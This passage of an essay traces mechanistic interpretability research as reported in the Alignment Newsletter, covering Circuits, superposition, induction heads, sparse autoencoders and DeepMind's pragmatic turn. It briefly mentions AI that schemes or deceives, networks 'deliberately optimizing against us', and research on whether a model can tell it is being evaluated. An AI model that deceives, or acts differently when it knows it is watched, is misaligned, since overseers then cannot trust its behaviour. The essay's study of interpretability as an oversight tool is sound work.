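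Hubinger's reply is reasonable for elaborate scheming, which probably needs a lot of machinery, but it is weaker for simpler faults. Researchers needed an activation atlas to notice the association between noodles and woks, even though nothing was concealing it. The size of the network also matters, because 5% of a billion weights is 50 million, as many as in a thousand curve circuits. His proposal also needs tools that can recognize the beginnings of deception, and no article in the Circuits thread had tried to do that.

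### How the claims stand now

The claim about features has held up better for directions than for single neurons. Olah and colleagues already knew of polysemantic neurons, including one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron that detected only cars. The next layer had no such neuron and instead spread the car feature across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

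A small example shows how that can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the network needs to represent dogs, cats and cars. A dog activates A, a cat activates B, and a car activates both. With each activation either 0 or 1, and negative totals set to zero as before, the next layer can recover all three:

dog = A − B

cat = B − A

car = A + B − 1

Neuron A now responds to dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic, and neither neuron alone represents cars. Cars correspond to the direction in which A and B rise together. The scheme fails if a dog and a cat appear in the same picture, because the next layer detects a car. It works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and a layer with hundreds of neurons can represent far more features than it has neurons.

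This makes single neurons a poor basic unit. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't tell which of them matter. By May 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to dictionary learning in its Transformer Circuits Thread. This method searches a layer's activations for a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from such a set.

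Dictionary learning has not settled the matter either. By April 2025 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks agreed with a colleague that sparse autoencoders partly explain activations, much as clustering does with other data, but will not find the "true representational directions" of a language model. That December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models in favor of work it could test on concrete safety problems. One of his reasons was a case in which steering a model's activations had worked better than more complicated methods. Steering usually means adding a chosen direction to the activations, so the case fits the idea that directions are meaningful, even if nobody can list them all.

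Circuits found in language models have had mixed results when tested. *Zoom In* aimed to build up accounts of whole models from small, well-tested circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that published circuits are far from random selections of a model's parts, but that most fall short of an ideal circuit. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit imitated the model. A study listed by MATS found that two well-known circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary examples of the task they were supposed to explain. This strengthens the 5% objection, because the part of the model's behavior left unexplained included ordinary cases.

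Universality has more support than it had in 2021, mainly for features. Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found neurons that link pictures and words in a language model originally trained only on text, a very different network from CLIP. Olah has made a much stronger claim than Shah did. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that different vision networks form the same circuits, "literally learning the same weights". That may be close to the truth for curve detectors. Finding similar neurons in two networks is much weaker evidence of shared circuits, because the networks can compute them in different ways.

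## Other methods, language models and the last issues, 2020 to 2022

The Circuits researchers spent thousands of hours looking at neurons. Issue #116, in 2020, covered a way to let a program write the first description. Jesse Mu and colleagues started from network dissection, a 2017 method that needs pictures in which people have labeled every pixel with what it shows. The program finds the areas of each picture where a neuron is highly active and compares them with the areas that have a given label:

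overlap = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

A is the set of pixels where the neuron is highly active, and C is the set of pixels with the label. The overlap is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels.

Mu and colleagues also let the program join labels with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a neuron is highly active on 100 pixels, 160 pixels show water or a river, and 80 pixels are in both sets. The overlap is 80/180, or 0.44. If 70 of those 160 pixels are blue and the neuron is active on 5 of the 70, then "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers 90 pixels, and the neuron is active on 75 of them. The overlap rises to 75/115, or 0.65.

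Some of the resulting descriptions, including this one, made sense. Others, such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom", seemed to join unrelated things, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. The researchers also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Many of its neurons responded to single words such as "nobody", which predicted the answer because the dataset was biased.

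The researchers also used the descriptions to fool an image classifier. They pasted an object from a neuron's description into an image, much as the Activation Atlas researchers had done with noodles, and the classifier changed its answer. Kirk, who wrote the summary and the opinion, thought this was a useful sign that the method was doing something meaningful, and that some other interpretability methods offered no such sign. It is a good test, because a wrong description would seldom produce a picture that fools the classifier. A partly right one could, though, and an overlap of 0.65 leaves much of the neuron's behavior unexplained. Kirk's main reservation was that the method needs a lot of human labeling and can't describe a neuron with a concept that nobody has labeled.

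### Too many standards

The following spring, issue #147 of the Alignment Newsletter highlighted a post by Peter Hase and Owen Shen that summarized 70 interpretability papers and linked to 90 more. Hase and Shen thought the field's concepts had become much clearer. Researchers now distinguished, for example, between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which matches what the model does. The methods had improved too, and researchers could sometimes find which training examples led to a prediction, or what change to an input would produce a different output.

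Evaluation was a worse problem, because researchers had proposed so many ways to judge an interpretability method that it was hard to know which to use, or which rival methods to compare a new one with. Hase and Shen suspected that authors were often unclear about what question they were trying to answer. Researchers publishing at vision, language and general machine learning conferences also formed three groups that mostly didn't cite one another, so they kept reinventing the same ideas. Shah called the post "great" and recommended reading it, but his opinion doesn't discuss these criticisms.

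AN #147 also covered research on structure that might make large networks easier to explain. Some networks divide their layers into branches that can't pass information to each other. In an article from the Circuits thread, Chelsea Voss and colleagues showed that related features tend to end up in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features were in the same branch, which had less than a 1 in 10²⁰ probability of happening by chance. Shah found it plausible that networks learn such groups even without branches, and that branches only make them visible. He compared the grouping to how an organization puts related jobs in one department to reduce communication between departments.

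Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for similar groups in networks without branches. In simple, fully connected networks, they found such groups more often than chance would predict, but results for convolutional networks were mixed. Shah wanted to know whether the groups became more distinct in larger models. He warned that this would be hard to measure, because a good division is also more likely to turn up by luck in a larger network.

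### A final layer that people can read

In issue #151 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized a simpler idea by Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. An image classifier's last layer computes a score for each class k by adding up features:

z(k) = Σᵢ wₖᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation of feature i, and wₖᵢ is its weight for that class. In an ordinary classifier the sum has 2,048 terms. The researchers made nearly all the weights zero, which left about 20 terms per class and lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. A person can look at feature visualizations for 20 features and see how they combine.

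They then tested whether people understood the result. Someone who knows that the class is "airplane" can guess the classifier's answer without understanding the classifier, so the researchers kept the class secret and showed participants only visualizations of five features that the classifier used for it. Participants had to pick which of three pictures the classifier would score highest for that class. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

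| Final layer | Correct when the top picture showed the secret class | Correct when it showed another class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 72% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 44% | 31% |

The sparse layer clearly helped. Shah liked the design because it kept people's prior knowledge out of the results, but he called the scores "very much a first step". He thought that people who really understood the model should score at least 95%. He also suggested studying earlier layers, since a sparse final layer doesn't explain how the network computes the 20 features.

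The same method exposed a fault in a language model meant to detect toxic comments. An earlier version had treated words such as "christianity" as signs of toxicity. The corrected version had simply learned a strong negative weight for them, so the researchers could make a toxic comment pass as harmless by adding "christianity" to it. This result meets Kirk's standard in a text model.

Shah noted that he had summarized this research because he happened to see and like a blog post about it. He said that most highlights were his picks of the most useful work in their field, but this one was not. He didn't generally follow the interpretability literature, which he called huge, so the newsletter's choice of interpretability papers depended partly on what he came across.

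### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #168* (October 2021) covered a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The call offered up to $1 million over two years for projects in four areas, including interpretability. Olah wrote the interpretability part and proposed completely reverse-engineering one modern network, such as an image classifier. This was only an intermediate goal, because safety would eventually require an efficient method that works on any network.

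Olah named scale as one of the main obstacles and polysemantic neurons as another. The largest example so far was the curve circuit, and he wanted researchers to look for structure, such as equivariance and branch specialization, that would drastically reduce the effort per parameter. Paul Christiano, commenting on Olah's text, was especially keen on explaining small parts of models without worrying much about scale. He thought such work could provide compelling warnings about future risks.

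Shah's opinion in AN #168 was more positive about interpretability than his remarks about billions of parameters seven months earlier. He wrote that it had the most obvious route to impact of the four areas, since people who understand a network's algorithm have a much better chance of catching problems, including cases where the network is "deliberately optimizing against us". He added that nearly everyone agreed further progress would be especially valuable. He was judging how valuable success would be, so he could still doubt that the methods would scale.

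### Taking a small transformer apart

Eight weeks later, Olah and his new colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the Circuits approach to language. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a code for that token. Each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers, and the transformer uses the final list to score each possible next token.

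Normal transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers left out the MLP layers, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

An attention layer contains several heads. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. For each earlier position j, and for i itself, a head computes

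match(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

W_Q and W_K are grids of learned weights, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A standard function, softmax, turns the matches into shares Aᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position i:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

W_Q and W_K therefore control which positions the head takes information from, and W_V and W_O control what it copies. One can study these two parts separately.

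In a one-layer model, the residual stream at each position is the token's code plus the outputs of the heads. Let tᵢ be the token at position i, W_E the grid that turns tokens into codes, and W_U the grid that turns the final list into scores. Multiplying the whole sum by W_U gives

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ

where h numbers the heads. The first term depends only on the current token, so all it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms is the effect of one earlier token through one head. Nothing else contributes to the prediction.

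The heads' terms amount to rules about three tokens. If "keep" appears earlier in the text and "in" is the current token, for example, a head can raise the score of "mind". The formula also implies that a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must wrongly favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's first part takes information from "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at", and its second part then raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, though they didn't measure how much these worsened the model's predictions.

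Even this model is hard to grasp as a whole. With about 50,000 possible tokens, the expanded grid for what one head copies has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how a large database works and how to query it, but can't hold its contents in their head.

### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The researchers found that small models mainly used this to form induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

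Take the text "green door near green". A person who notices the repetition would guess "door" next. The model can do it in two steps. A head in the first layer copies information from each position to the one after it:

| Position | Token | Added by the first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | nothing |
| 2 | door | "the previous token was green" |
| 3 | near | "the previous token was door" |
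| 4 | green | "the previous token was near" |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 compares its current token, "green", with the previous-token information at every position. In symbols,

match(i, j) ≈ tᵢ · M tⱼ₋₁

where M is a grid that gives a high value when the two tokens are the same. Only position 2 matches. If a match is worth 5 and everything else 0, softmax gives position 2 a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%. The head then copies the token found there, which raises the score of "door".

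A one-layer model can't do this, because its heads have no information about what came before "door". It can raise the score of "door" only if it learned in training that "door" is likely to follow "green". To check that induction heads don't rely on such knowledge, the researchers repeated a sequence of random tokens three times. The heads still found the right positions. As the explanation requires, one part of the weights matched identical tokens and the other copied them. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since random tokens rule out most alternatives based on ordinary language.

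Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads, built in the same basic way. But MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so the researchers expected to explain less than a third of a large model this way. Further progress seemed to require neurons with clear individual meanings, and the researchers had found few. A commenter on AN #116, however, had predicted that much larger networks would rely less on polysemantic neurons.

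The paper partly answers Shah's question about what might play the role of equivariance in language. The model's output is a sum of separate paths, and this structure makes each path easier to study. But the paths aren't copies of one another, so there is no equivalent of the 50-fold saving for curves.

### The last three issues

The newsletter never summarized the paper, and only three issues came out after it. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022) appeared on January 23, a month after the paper. *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022) followed on July 5, and the Alignment Newsletter Podcast (2022) recording of #173 came out on July 21.

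Issue #171 of the Alignment Newsletter deals mainly with two debates about how dangerous and how sudden advanced AI will be. The item closest to interpretability is a prize for data to train language models to write out their thoughts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped would make the models easier to understand. Issue #172 contains only announcements and job advertisements. Issue #173 covers the capabilities of language models from DeepMind. The closest it comes to interpretability is a remark by Shah about "social neurons" in a game-playing agent, which detect whether an expert player is present.

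One researcher introduced the paper on the Alignment Forum, where Shah posted the newsletter, describing it as clearly the most exciting progress in interpretability since Circuits.

In issue #172 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah attributed the gap of more than five months to being very busy and "also a bit tired of writing it". He meant to resume, though perhaps not weekly, but published only one more issue. These reasons don't explain why the paper is missing from #171. The newsletter also missed another important work, a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Shah had said in #171 that he would try to summarize the report the next week, but neither of the remaining issues has that summary.

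### Sparse autoencoders and the retreat from full explanation

Shah continued to work on the question at DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023. In a 2024 overview of the company's safety research, he and two colleagues called mechanistic interpretability an important part of their strategy. They said it had recently focused on sparse autoencoders, which were the main hope for dealing with polysemantic neurons.

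A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations x from a longer list of features f, and x̂ is the rebuilt copy. According to *Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders*, the longer list often has four times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term measures errors in the copy. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. In the earlier example, two neurons represented dogs, cats and cars, and a car activated both. An autoencoder could describe a car with two features, as "dog plus cat", or learn a third feature for cars and use only that one. Using one feature incurs a smaller penalty, so the penalty can separate meanings that share neurons.

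The method produced recognizable features, including one for God in a very small model with 512 neurons. *The Story So Far* describes the excitement that followed and the tens of millions of dollars that went into the field.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah. The team tested whether the autoencoders' features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially kinds of requests that were not in the detector's training data. They compared detectors built on these features with a linear probe, which multiplies each raw activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe did better. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't call them useless.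 As a co-author, Shah stood behind this result, but that doesn't show how far his own opinion of interpretability had changed.

Size alone doesn't explain the failure. The raw activations contained the information that the detector needed, and the autoencoder's features had lost some of it or made it harder to use. One test on one kind of task isn't enough to conclude that all such autoencoders have this fault, but it was the sort of practical comparison that Hase and Shen had found hard to agree on.

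Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the transformer paper and the 2025 report, led the team. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, because the obstacles are too great to overcome before companies deploy AI at or above human level. When Nanda presented the team's new direction that December, his first example addressed a much narrower question than how the whole model works. It was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

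Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that when people don't understand a model's mechanisms, they can't predict or rule out harmful behavior, and they struggle to find out how serious the danger is. He concluded that dealing with these risks would require a much better understanding of how models work internally.

Shah's caution in 2021 about moving from a curve circuit to language models has held up well for complete explanations. The largest model in AN #173, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, 5.6 million times as many as the curve circuit, and nobody has come close to reducing the work per parameter by that much. His caution applies less to tools that answer one question about a model, such as linear probes, which can be useful without explaining the other parameters. But these tools can't reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, and Olah wanted to understand the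 whole network in order to find such problems.
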